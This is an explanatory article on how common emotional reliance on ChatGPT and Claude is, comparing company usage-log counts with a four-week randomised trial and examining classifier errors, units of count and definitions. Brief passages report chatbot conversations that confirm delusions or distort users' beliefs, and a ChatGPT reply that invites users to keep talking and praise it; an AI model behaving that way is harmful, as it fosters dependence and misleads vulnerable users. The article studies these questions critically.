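# Emotional reliance on chatbots: rare in usage logs, worrying in controlled studies

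## The two sets of findings and what is needed to compare them

ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, and Claude, made by Anthropic, are general-purpose chatbots. People mostly use them for writing, programming and looking things up, but some turn to them for comfort, company or advice about personal relationships. Two sets of findings about this emotional use are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found such use in 2.9% of Claude conversations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people through a four-week trial. Those who spent the most time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it than those who spent less.

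Both sets of findings come from the same collaboration. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the trial together, alongside a study of ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that emotional engagement was rare in everyday use and that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes.

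This could mean that public worry was out of proportion to how people actually use chatbots. Iyer (2025), in *People use AI for companionship much less than we're led to think*, blamed an "overabundance of attention" for the impression that emotional attachment to chatbots is commonplace. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* likewise describes relationships and personal reflection as a "niche" use of ChatGPT, "contrary to common narratives". This argument is reasonable, because newspapers report on the man who fell in love with a chatbot and not on the millions who asked one for a recipe, whereas a count of conversations includes them all. Most of the emotional conversations on Claude were also requests for advice or coaching rather than romantic exchanges.

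The other reading is that small percentages hide a serious problem. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI gave the same percentage for users who seem heavily attached to the chatbot. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* says that most people are probably fine, but raises the concern that sufficiently compelling chatbots will draw others away from human company. In the same article, Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the trial, pointed out that ChatGPT is mainly a tool for work, and that effects on well-being will matter more as companies build chatbots meant as companions. Surveys also give much higher figures than usage logs. Gizmodo cites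 one by Common Sense Media, which studies children's media use, in which about one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships. Only adults may use Claude, so its figures leave out teenagers.

Both sides accept the published numbers but disagree about what the numbers are evidence of. The answer depends on how the researchers produced them.

### Counting conversations without reading them

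Chatbot companies store their users' conversations, and figures such as the 2.9% come from these usage logs. Staff could not read millions of conversations, and most users would not want them to, so a language model reads them instead. Researchers first draw a random sample. Because every conversation has the same chance of being chosen, the share of emotional conversations in the sample comes very close to the share in all traffic. Sampling error is a minor worry in studies of a million conversations, where the sample's share would rarely differ from a true share of 3% by more than about 0.03 of a percentage point.

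The next step is to apply a classifier, which here means a language model given a written question. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote twenty-five of them for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. For one classifier, the question is whether the chatbot's message uses a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie". The model reads the message together with the lines before it and returns yes, no or unsure. Other classifiers detect other signs of this kind, called affective cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. The program keeps the labels and discards the text.

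Anthropic's tool, first named Clio and now Anthropic Insights, gives researchers a table of totals. It works much as Anthropic (2026) describes it for outside researchers. A researcher types in a question, such as what type of guidance a person is asking for, Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the researcher gets back categories with a percentage beside each. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes further safeguards. The tool drops any category that contains too few accounts or conversations, and a model then removes categories whose descriptions still contain private details. The team tested the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. That is a good score for sorting by subject, but it is harder to tell whether someone wants company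 than whether they want help with a spreadsheet, so an emotional category needs its own accuracy check.

This privacy makes classification errors hard to catch, because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that a poorly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them. Rare behavior is especially hard to measure because false positives can outnumber real cases. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 shows signs of unhealthy attachment, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so a true share of 0.1% would appear to be about 1.1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point by comparison with rare diseases, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than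 sick ones. A classifier that misses most real cases would instead push the estimate down.

A percentage from the logs can be a share of messages, conversations or people, and these can differ widely. Suppose 100 people each have ten conversations in a week, for a total of 1,000. If ten of them each discuss a personal problem in one conversation, then 1% of conversations are emotional and 10% of people had one. If one person has all ten of those conversations, both shares are 1%. The share of messages is lower still if only a few messages in each of those conversations concern the problem. OpenAI reported potential signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of people active in a given week and 0.03% of messages, but did not publish the share of conversations.

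Journalists have confused these units more than once. TechRadar's *5 ways you could use AI for help and support* reported 2.9% of Claude's conversations as 2.9% of its users, and Gizmodo reported a share of ChatGPT's messages as a share of people. The first error matters here because Anthropic did not analyse individual users, so nobody can work out from the 2.9% how many people it involves.

### What a randomised trial can compare

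Logs record what people type to a chatbot but rarely show whether they saw friends that week, so researchers have to ask. In a randomised trial, they recruit volunteers, measure them with questionnaires, randomly assign each one to a condition, and measure them again at the end. Random assignment matters because, on average, it balances the groups on traits such as shyness and enthusiasm for chatbots, and on traits nobody measured. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the condition.

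Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text or one of two voice settings, and to discuss a particular type of topic. Participants had to talk for at least five minutes a day but chose whether to continue, so the link between longer use and loneliness is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from the randomly assigned conditions.

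A correlation between chatbot use and loneliness may arise because long hours with a chatbot make people lonely, because lonely people choose to spend long hours with one (a selection effect), or because something else, such as losing a job, causes both. The press drew opposite conclusions from the same pair of studies. Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier", while New Atlas took the research to indicate that lonely people are more likely to seek an emotional connection with a bot.

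The trial itself offers some evidence of selection. Phang and colleagues found that participants who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT more, though the correlation was slight (−0.09, where 0 is no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores when they related usage to final loneliness, which addresses the simplest version of the objection but doesn't account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might well have both grown lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

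Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots for company, and that use may deepen their loneliness over time. Hedrih (2026) reports this finding from a study in *Psychological Science* that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for twelve months.

### Topic, reliance, dependence and harm

Even a perfect count and a perfect trial could talk past each other, because "emotional use" covers at least four different things.

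Anthropic classified individual conversations, counting one as affective if it was a personal exchange "motivated by emotional or psychological needs". This covers a question about a quarrel with a colleague as well as a search for friendship. The figure depends heavily on the definition. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported roughly 6% the following year, using a definition that also included personal decisions about health, careers and money, but excluded conversations in which nobody was asking what to do.

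Emotional reliance is a pattern in a person's life of leaning on a chatbot for emotional support. Much of it may be as harmless as keeping a diary. OpenAI is concerned only about signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. A single conversation is weak evidence of such attachment, because a person can confide in a chatbot once and never do so again.

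The trials measure emotional dependence with a questionnaire. Fang and colleagues took the "craving" questions from an existing scale of dependence on other people and reworded them to refer to a chatbot. The questions measure, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much participants feel they need the chatbot and how distressed they are without it. The score does not take into account what participants talked about. A separate questionnaire covers compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life.

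Harm means that someone is worse off than they would otherwise have been, for instance because they stopped seeing friends or put off getting treatment. It is hard to know what would otherwise have happened. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic notes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. The four-week trial cannot show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because all of them used one. Eric Topol, a physician and researcher, argued in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) that relieving someone's anxiety very briefly is not the goal, and that the field needs large, rigorous, longer trials to look for lasting benefits. Such trials are also needed to look for lasting damage.

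One of these four can be present without the other three. For example, a woman named Ana might ask Claude one evening how to apologise to her sister, talk it through, phone her sister the next day and not raise the matter with Claude again. A classifier would correctly mark the conversation as affective. But Ana does not rely on Claude for support, she would score near the bottom of the dependence questionnaire, and if anything the conversation did her good.

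Daniel, a hypothetical shop owner, consults ChatGPT for hours a day about prices, stock and emails to suppliers. He never mentions his feelings. When the service goes down, he becomes anxious and puts off every decision until it returns. Daniel could score high on felt need and on distress, but a count of emotional conversations would not include him. Whether he is harmed would still depend on what happens to his shop, his confidence and his evenings.

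The trial by Fang and colleagues makes a user like Daniel plausible but does not show how common such users are. In the first version of their paper, they described a "technology-dependent" pattern in which high dependence went with long use, practical topics and little emotional content. They cautioned that they had linked each of these features to dependence separately, and that the features need not occur together in one person. The pattern was also based partly on differences between the assigned topics, which is hard to reconcile with the revised abstract's report of no significant effects from the conditions.

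## Claude: affective conversations in 2.9 percent of traffic

Anthropic arrived at 2.9% by taking a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from 6 to 18 April 2025 and filtering out nearly all of them, according to its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). All the sampled conversations came from people on Claude's free plan or on Pro, a paid plan for individuals.

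Anthropic first used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of Claude, to remove conversations whose main purpose was to produce a piece of content. This filter excluded social media posts, cover letters and non-interactive short stories, but kept help with a personal letter to a friend. Anthropic reasoned that people who ask for content are using Claude as a tool rather than as someone to talk to. An early test on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, had also turned up many requests such as advertisements for coaching businesses, which a classifier could easily mistake for coaching.

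The same model then sorted the remaining conversations into six affective categories: interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling (including psychotherapy), companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay. It could choose several categories for one conversation, or "other" if none fitted. Coaching had to concern personal growth, so sports and business coaching did not count. Companionship meant that the person wanted friendship, relief from loneliness or an emotional connection from Claude or a character it was playing. Requests for help writing a message to comfort a friend fell under "other".

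Finally, the researchers dropped roleplays with fewer than four user messages because they did not consider such short exchanges properly interactive. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the full sample of 4,459,238. The full sample includes the content creation removed in the first cut, so the affective share of the conversations that survived that cut is higher than 2.9%.

Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, or fewer than 22,300 in the sample. Romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1%, or fewer than 4,500. Anthropic attributes the second figure to Claude's training, which discourages such roleplay, so the figure partly reflects what Claude is trained to accept. The four-message minimum lowers it further, because it excludes, for example, a man who asks Claude to play his girlfriend, is refused and leaves after two messages.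 These percentages are a poor guide to how people use companion apps.

Anthropic also found that counselling and coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the person had come for something else. In conversations with fifty or more user messages, people worked through many subjects, including psychological trauma and conflicts at work. A conversation of that length counts once, the same as a two-line question.

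### Checking the labels

To check Claude's labels, three people first labelled 11 conversations and settled their disagreements, then independently labelled 100. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share them, for instance by sending feedback or reporting a bug. The human labels matched Claude's 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was content creation, but 84.3% of the time on its affective type. With about 100 conversations, chance alone could move the second figure by roughly seven percentage points either way. People who send feedback may also have different conversations from other users.

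An agreement rate counts both the affective conversations that Claude missed and the ordinary ones it wrongly included, so it does not show whether 2.9% is too high or too low. Claude did wrongly include some conversations. Its instructions excluded conversations *about* therapy, such as writing case summaries, but Anthropic found people in the counselling category, probably therapists, who were drafting clinical documents and assessment materials. Anthropic also found a group of "companionship" conversations about difficulties in romantic relationships that belonged under interpersonal advice. That error inflates the share for companionship but doesn't change the 2.9%.

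To find missed cases, the researchers had Claude separately judge whether 116,015 conversations, none of them content creation, were emotionally significant to the user. The six categories had covered 86% of the conversations Claude judged significant. Many of the rest concerned medical information, the meaning of dreams or the analysis of poems, topics Anthropic had deliberately left out.

The categories caught 86% of the significant conversations, which puts a rough ceiling on how many they missed. The ones they caught make up at most 2.9% of traffic, so the missing 14% make up at most about 0.5%, for a total of at most 3.4%. However, Claude supplied both labels, so if it tends to miss distress that people express indirectly or in a particular language, it would miss it both times.

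Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers not to cite its log tool's 94% accuracy on artificial conversations in support of judgements about users' emotional states. The evidence supports "a few percent" under Anthropic's definition, but it is too thin to support a figure as precise as 2.9 percent.

### Why a rise in mood is weak evidence of benefit

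Anthropic also examined whether people sounded better or worse as they talked, using affective conversations with at least six user messages and excluding roleplay. Claude rated the tone of the first three and last three user messages on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), in steps of 0.5. On average, people's tone became slightly more positive in coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice.

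A small average rise could occur even if some people improved a great deal while others got much worse. Anthropic checked for this and found that the distribution of changes had a single peak close to zero, with few large changes in either direction. This is decent evidence that conversations with Claude don't routinely make people feel worse while they are talking.

It is much weaker evidence that the conversations do people good. The researchers told Claude to ignore the subject and rate only how people expressed themselves, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a message to rate as positive. That rule is sensible for measuring tone, but a person who sounded calmer could be rated as more positive while being in more danger.

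Anthropic notes that people may simply state their problem first. Suppose a woman opens with three unhappy messages about her father's diagnosis and ends with three practical ones about hospital visiting hours. Claude would score the change from negative to neutral as +0.5, even if she felt the same throughout. People may also match the chatbot's tone. The Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford, for which Anthropic has run studies on Claude traffic, found in early results that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer.

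Even if the woman's mood did improve, she might have calmed down just as much by ringing her brother, and the study has no comparison group to test this. It also doesn't follow her after her last message, and Anthropic says that it cannot claim lasting emotional benefits.

People can also be pleased with a conversation that harms them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for Claude conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the conversation. Some of these users told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes", which a tone classifier would presumably score as positive.

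### What 1.15 conversations per user can show

Anthropic says that a small group of very heavy users does not drive its results, because no affective category contained more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample. It adds that such users may still exist.

That caveat matters a lot because a random sample contains only some of each person's conversations. Suppose 1,000 people have an affective conversation with Claude on each of the study's thirteen days, and another 13,000 people have just one in that time. Each group has 13,000 conversations. Researchers then draw one conversation in twenty at random.

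| | People | Conversations | Conversations in sample | People in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 1,000 | 13,000 | 650 | 487 |
| One-time users | 13,000 | 13,000 | 650 | 650 |
| Total | 14,000 | 26,000 | 1,300 | 1,137 |

The 650 conversations from one-time users come from 650 different people. Each daily user has thirteen conversations that could be sampled, and the chance that none of them is sampled is 0.95^13, or about 51%. About 487 of the 1,000 daily users therefore appear in the sample, most of them only once or twice. The sample has 1,300 conversations from 1,137 users, or 1.14 per user, which is just under Anthropic's maximum. Yet daily users have half of the conversations while making up only 7% of all users in the example.

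The figure is even less informative at a lower sampling rate. If researchers drew one conversation in a hundred, the same population would give about 1.03 conversations per user, and a population made up entirely of daily users would give only 1.06. If they drew one in ten, the population of daily users would give 1.74, so a result of 1.15 would rule it out. Anthropic published the size of its sample but not the total traffic, so readers cannot tell which of these cases applies.

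The 1.15 figure makes it unlikely that a handful of accounts with thousands of conversations each produced much of the 2.9%, because such accounts would turn up many times even in a thin sample. It does not rule out a sizeable minority who confide in Claude every day, and the dispute centres on these people.

Anthropic did not study emotional dependence, which its researchers say is difficult for them to examine without following individual users over time. They also left extreme patterns of use and the reinforcement of delusions to later work. Their finding that few conversations are affective is therefore compatible with almost any level of dependence among the people who have those conversations.

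### The 6% figure from 2026

Anthropic's next study of personal conversations, a report on personal guidance, found a share about twice as large. Anthropic drew 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them so that each user counted only once, leaving about 639,000. A classifier found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in 37,657 of these, or 5.9%, which Anthropic rounds to 6%.

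The two studies used very different definitions, so their figures don't show that emotional use of Claude doubled in a year. Health and wellness made up 27% of the requests for guidance, and personal finance made up 11%. These included questions about medication doses and credit card debt, most of which would not have counted as affective in 2025.

The same data also don't show a fall in conversations about relationships, because the 2026 study filed each conversation under one main topic, while the 2025 study allowed several. Relationships were the main topic in 12% of the 2026 guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the 639,000. In 2025, interpersonal advice and coaching made up most of the 2.9%.

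Counting each user once also changes the result. Suppose one person has eleven conversations about code and nine others have one conversation each, and one of those nine conversations is a request for personal guidance. Personal guidance makes up 5% of the twenty conversations, but 10% when each user is counted once. This filter removed more than a third of Anthropic's sample, so it could have had a large effect. It could have raised or lowered the share, depending on whether the heaviest users mostly write code or mostly talk about themselves.

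The mix of people and tasks on Claude was shifting too. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) found that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. More casual users had signed up, and coursework had fallen, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Programmers were also moving their work from the Claude website to tools that connect to the model directly. If 30 conversations in 1,000 are affective and 200 conversations about code move elsewhere, the affective share rises from 3% to 3.75%, even though the number of affective conversations stays the same.

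The days of the week sampled probably made little difference to the 2.9%. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turn to Claude more for emotional support. Sampling too many weekend days would therefore overstate affective use, but the 2025 study's thirteen days included three, close to the usual proportion.

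To measure growth, Anthropic would need to apply the 2025 definitions, classifier and sampling method to a later period. None of its later studies does this.

### Attachment and reliance within single conversations

Between those two studies, Anthropic researchers measured something closer to emotional dependence. Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that the person was attached to the chatbot and for signs that they relied on it to function.

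The attachment and reliance scales both run from none through mild and moderate to severe. Mild attachment is a comfortable routine. In moderate attachment, the chatbot has begun to replace a relationship, as when someone tells it "you understand me better than anyone". People with severe attachment no longer know who they are without it. Moderate reliance means having difficulty functioning without the chatbot, and severe reliance means being unable to.

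Anthropic reports severe attachment in about one conversation in 1,200 and severe reliance in about one in 2,500. Milder signs of each appeared in about one in 150. Moderate and severe cases together made up 0.28% of conversations for attachment (4,150) and 0.26% for reliance (3,850). In the attachment cases, Claude most often served as a substitute therapist, though romantic partnerships were also common. In about a quarter of the reliance cases, the person seemed to have no working support from other people.

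These figures are rough. A first filter, meant to remove conversations with little relevance, also removed slightly more than 10% of those with moderate or severe signs of any of the problems the researchers were looking for, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. The researchers also report that over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. It counts a conversation as a match even if Claude rates it as severe and the human rates it as moderate, although the count of severe cases depends on that distinction.

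More basically, dependence develops over weeks, but the researchers looked at each conversation on its own. They could detect dependence only when someone said so or showed it within a single conversation, for instance by asking Claude whether to shower or eat first. Daniel, the hypothetical shop owner who panics when ChatGPT goes down, would also go uncounted if he used Claude and discussed only prices and stock.

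The same paper contains the closest thing to a trend that Anthropic has published. Sharma and colleagues applied one set of classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe warning signs rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The warning signs included attachment and reliance, but the one that rose most was vulnerability, which covers people in a crisis or under severe strain. Unlike the 2.9% and the 6%, these figures come from a single method, but users chose which conversations to rate. As Claude improved, for example, they may have complained less about simple mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause of the rise.

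All these counts come from Anthropic's own data. In Guo's article *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, makes a general complaint about company reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public collection of 24,521 conversations with various chatbots, gathered with their users' consent. A 3% share would amount to some 700 of these conversations, enough for a rough check. But at Anthropic's rate for severe attachment, the collection would contain only about twenty cases, and people with sensitive conversations may well be less likely to share them.

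Outside groups such as the Oxford lab can now study their own questions using a much larger sample of Claude traffic, about 250,000 conversations per group. But Anthropic still draws the sample and runs the classifier, and the Oxford lab's early results do not include a new count of affective conversations.

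## ChatGPT: personal topics in 1.9 percent of messages, attachment in 0.15 percent of weekly users

The largest study of ChatGPT traffic also found few personal messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% as games and role play. These are shares of single messages, whereas Anthropic counted whole conversations. Six of the paper's seven authors had ties to OpenAI, according to Duke Fuqua's *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* The seventh, David Deming, is an economist at Harvard.

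The messages date from May 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the sample as 1.5 million conversations, while *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a newsletter summary, describes it as 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations.

The sample's exclusions matter more than its exact size. United Nations University notes that the study leaves out under-18s, people who use ChatGPT without logging in, and business and education accounts. Excluding business accounts probably raises the share of personal messages, since employees use those accounts mainly for work, while excluding teenagers may lower it.

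OpenAI's own model GPT-5 assigned each sampled message one of 24 topics, using the ten messages before it as context. Deming explains that the team labelled messages rather than whole conversations because many people keep a single long-running conversation that jumps between subjects, so one label for all of it would mean little. But ten messages of context can miss a lot. If a woman tells ChatGPT about her divorce and, thirty messages later, asks what to cook for one person, GPT-5 would label her question as a recipe request because the divorce falls outside that context.

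Each message also gets only one topic, so a request for help wording a letter to an estranged father counts under writing or relationships, but not both.

The team checked GPT-5's labels against human judgements of messages from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic used in an early test. Nobody read the ChatGPT messages in the study, so the check covered other people's messages, which may be less private. Such a check is also weak for rare topics, because a thousand messages would include about 19 on relationships and personal reflection, too few to tell reliably whether the classifier misses a tenth or a quarter of them.

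### Why "expressing" comes to 11%

The same paper puts 11% of messages under "expressing", nearly five times the share for relationships and role play combined, but this is not the true share of emotional use.

The 11% comes from a separate classifier that sorts messages by what the person wants, whatever the subject. It labels 49% of messages "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% "doing" (requesting a piece of work) and the rest "expressing". OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the study with newer data, defines expressing as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action.

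"Good morning" would presumably count as expressing, and so would "Thanks, that worked" after an hour of debugging, although its topic is programming. Even if all messages about relationships and all role play counted as expressing, they would make up only 2.3 of the 11 percentage points.

Many emotional messages also fall outside the 11%. "Should I ring my sister?" counts as asking, and a request for a goodnight message from an imaginary boyfriend counts as doing. The true share of emotional use could therefore be higher or lower than 11%.

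Some emotional use is probably classified as practical guidance, the largest topic at 28.3% of messages. Tutoring accounts for 10.2 points of that, and the other 18.1 cover how-to advice, creative ideas, and health, fitness, beauty and self-care. A man who hasn't slept well since his wife left might ask for breathing exercises, which sounds like self-care. A mother might ask how to tell her children about a divorce, which sounds like how-to advice. If, hypothetically, one in ten of the non-tutoring messages served an emotional need, they would add 1.8 points and nearly double the 1.9%. The result therefore depends heavily on a boundary between topics that the researchers drew for other purposes.

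### Is therapy the leading use of chatbots?

An article in *Harvard Business Review* named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. Deming replied that the article relied on posts in forums such as Reddit and Quora, and that ChatGPT's traffic contradicts it.

He is right about the volume of emotional use. People write forum posts about things that surprise or move them, and rarely about routine tasks such as shortening an email. Even if many emotional messages were misclassified, emotional use would still be far below writing, at 28.1%. The result also fits the 2.9% that Anthropic found on Claude, although the two companies used different definitions and units.

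According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, so a 1.9% share still meant more than 47 million messages a day about relationships or personal reflection. OpenAI calls both self-expression and coding "niche" activities, but programming's 4.2% share of messages doesn't show that ChatGPT is unimportant to programmers.

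A topic can also grow rapidly while its share of messages stays constant. By Deming's figures, messages were split roughly evenly between work and other uses in June 2024. Over the next year, work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages grew eightfold, so total traffic grew more than fivefold, as did any topic that kept its share.

The number of messages on a topic also doesn't show how much it matters to people. A student might send forty messages about an essay and one about whether to leave university. The study would give the essay forty times the weight, even though the reply about leaving could affect her far more.

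Gizmodo asked whether people who use ChatGPT as a therapist or friend send more messages and come back more often, which a share of all messages cannot show. (The same article wrongly gave 0.4% as the share for relationships and personal reflection, when that figure is for games and role play.) In earlier work with the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI warned that emotional use by a small group "may not be noticeable when averaging overall platform trends". Surveys that count people instead of messages give far higher figures. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports such use by nearly one-third of adult users of generative AI.

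OpenAI's later data do not show how common personal messages are now. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice stood at 28.1% in the latest Signals release, almost unchanged from the original study. But Signals reports only high-level topics, so messages about relationships could have become more common within one of them without anyone outside OpenAI noticing. It also excludes people who have opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their conversations (OpenAI, 2026), and people who discuss their marriages with ChatGPT may well be more likely than others to opt out.

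According to an internal OpenAI document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, takes these figures from a *New York Times* report of 29 November. That would be about 7% of all conversations, much higher than the 1.9% of messages in the 2025 study.

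Part of the gap could arise because one figure counts messages and the other counts conversations. If people briefly mention a partner during long conversations about other things, the share of conversations will be higher than the share of messages. But if each conversation kept to one topic, conversations about relationships would have to be about a quarter as long as the average to produce the gap, which seems unlikely. The document may also use a broader definition, or people may be asking for more advice than in 2025. An OpenAI employee passed the document to the newspaper. Without its definitions, it is impossible to tell how much each explanation contributes.

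According to Faisal, OpenAI's researchers also warn in the document that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions. Topic counts can't confirm or refute this because they don't measure how the advice affects people.

### Signs of attachment in 0.15% of weekly users

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", which is closer to harm than discussing personal topics.

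OpenAI's written guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from attachment that comes at the expense of the rest of a person's life. Researchers can rarely confirm from a chat log whether a user's attachment fits that definition.

The estimate is also worded more loosely than the definition. "Potentially heightened" attachment could describe someone whose marriage is suffering or someone who is just fonder of ChatGPT than most people are. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the classifier's instructions or specify how strong the signs of attachment had to be.

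In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent about 17.5 billion messages a week, or 25 each. If traffic per person was similar in October, and OpenAI counted everyone who sent at least one flagged message, the two percentages imply that flagged users sent an average of roughly five such messages a week. A million people may each have sent about five, or a large number may have sent one each while a small number sent hundreds.

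OpenAI calls the estimate initial and warns that it may change materially as the company refines its definitions and methods. It also says that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, so a later figure of 0.10%, for example, would not on its own show that fewer people had become attached.

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97%. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

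Better replies may reduce attachment over time, but these numbers do not show that they have. In OpenAI's own example, a person says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and the improved ChatGPT thanks them and encourages them to connect with others. The person's message shows the same attachment however ChatGPT replies. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* objected even to the improved reply, because it ends by asking what makes ChatGPT easier or better to talk to than people. That question invites the person to keep talking and to praise the chatbot.

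### "Extremely rare" or 1.2 million people

OpenAI describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". It uses milder language for conversations that show emotional reliance, saying they are hard to detect and measure "given how rare they are". Platformer calculated that the 0.15% amounts to 1.2 million people with a potentially unhealthy bond to a chatbot, and called the totals "disturbingly large in absolute terms".

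Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* added the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, the 0.15% with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the 0.15% with signs of attachment to get nearly three million people. That total counts some users more than once, because OpenAI says the groups overlap. If they overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 1.2 million.

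The critics' arithmetic is otherwise correct, and so is the word "rare". The rate is more useful for judging how common the problem is among users, while the count matters more to a company or health service deciding how much help to provide. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. At the same volume, their rate for severe attachment would give about 83,000.

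Neither number measures how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Platformer points out that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will inevitably have many conversations with people who are unwell. It asks how far chatbots trigger or worsen these conditions. The loneliness behind an attachment to a chatbot can also arise without one.

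Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new figures within six months or a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) came out four months later and announced further safeguards, including a way for adults to name a trusted contact who can be notified when the user may need support. Neither it nor OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which reported on ChatGPT use by country in August, gave a new estimate of attachment. The February update put weekly users at more than 900 million, so an unchanged 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people. But OpenAI has been trying to change how ChatGPT responds to attachment, and there is no good reason to assume the share stayed the same.

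### How false alarms change the count

The 1.2 million figure also depends on how many false alarms OpenAI's classifier raises. OpenAI does not give the classifier's error rates, so the rates below are assumptions, chosen to show how much errors could change the figure.

Suppose that 0.15% of users really have an unhealthy attachment, and that the classifier catches 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, the measured share is 0.22%, and about 55% of the flags are correct. If it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, the measured share rises to 1.1% with the same number of attached users, and only about 11% of the flags are correct.

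This example starts from a known true share. OpenAI's readers have the opposite problem, because they know the published share and want the true one. If the 0.15% is simply the share of users that the classifier flagged, the calculation can run backwards:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

The table applies this to a measured share of 0.15%, again assuming that the classifier catches 80% of real cases.

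| Assumed false-alarm rate | True share of users | People among 800 million | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.19% | 1.5 million | 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.13% | 1.0 million | 67% |
| 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.5 million | 33% |
| 0.14% | 0.01% | 0.1 million | 7% |

The classifier's false-alarm rate cannot be as high as 1%, because false alarms alone would then push the measured share far above 0.15%. This is somewhat reassuring about the classifier's quality, but on these assumptions the true number could still be anywhere from about 100,000 to 1.5 million. It would be higher if the classifier caught fewer than 80% of real cases. OpenAI may have corrected its estimate for such errors before publishing it, in which case the table does not apply.

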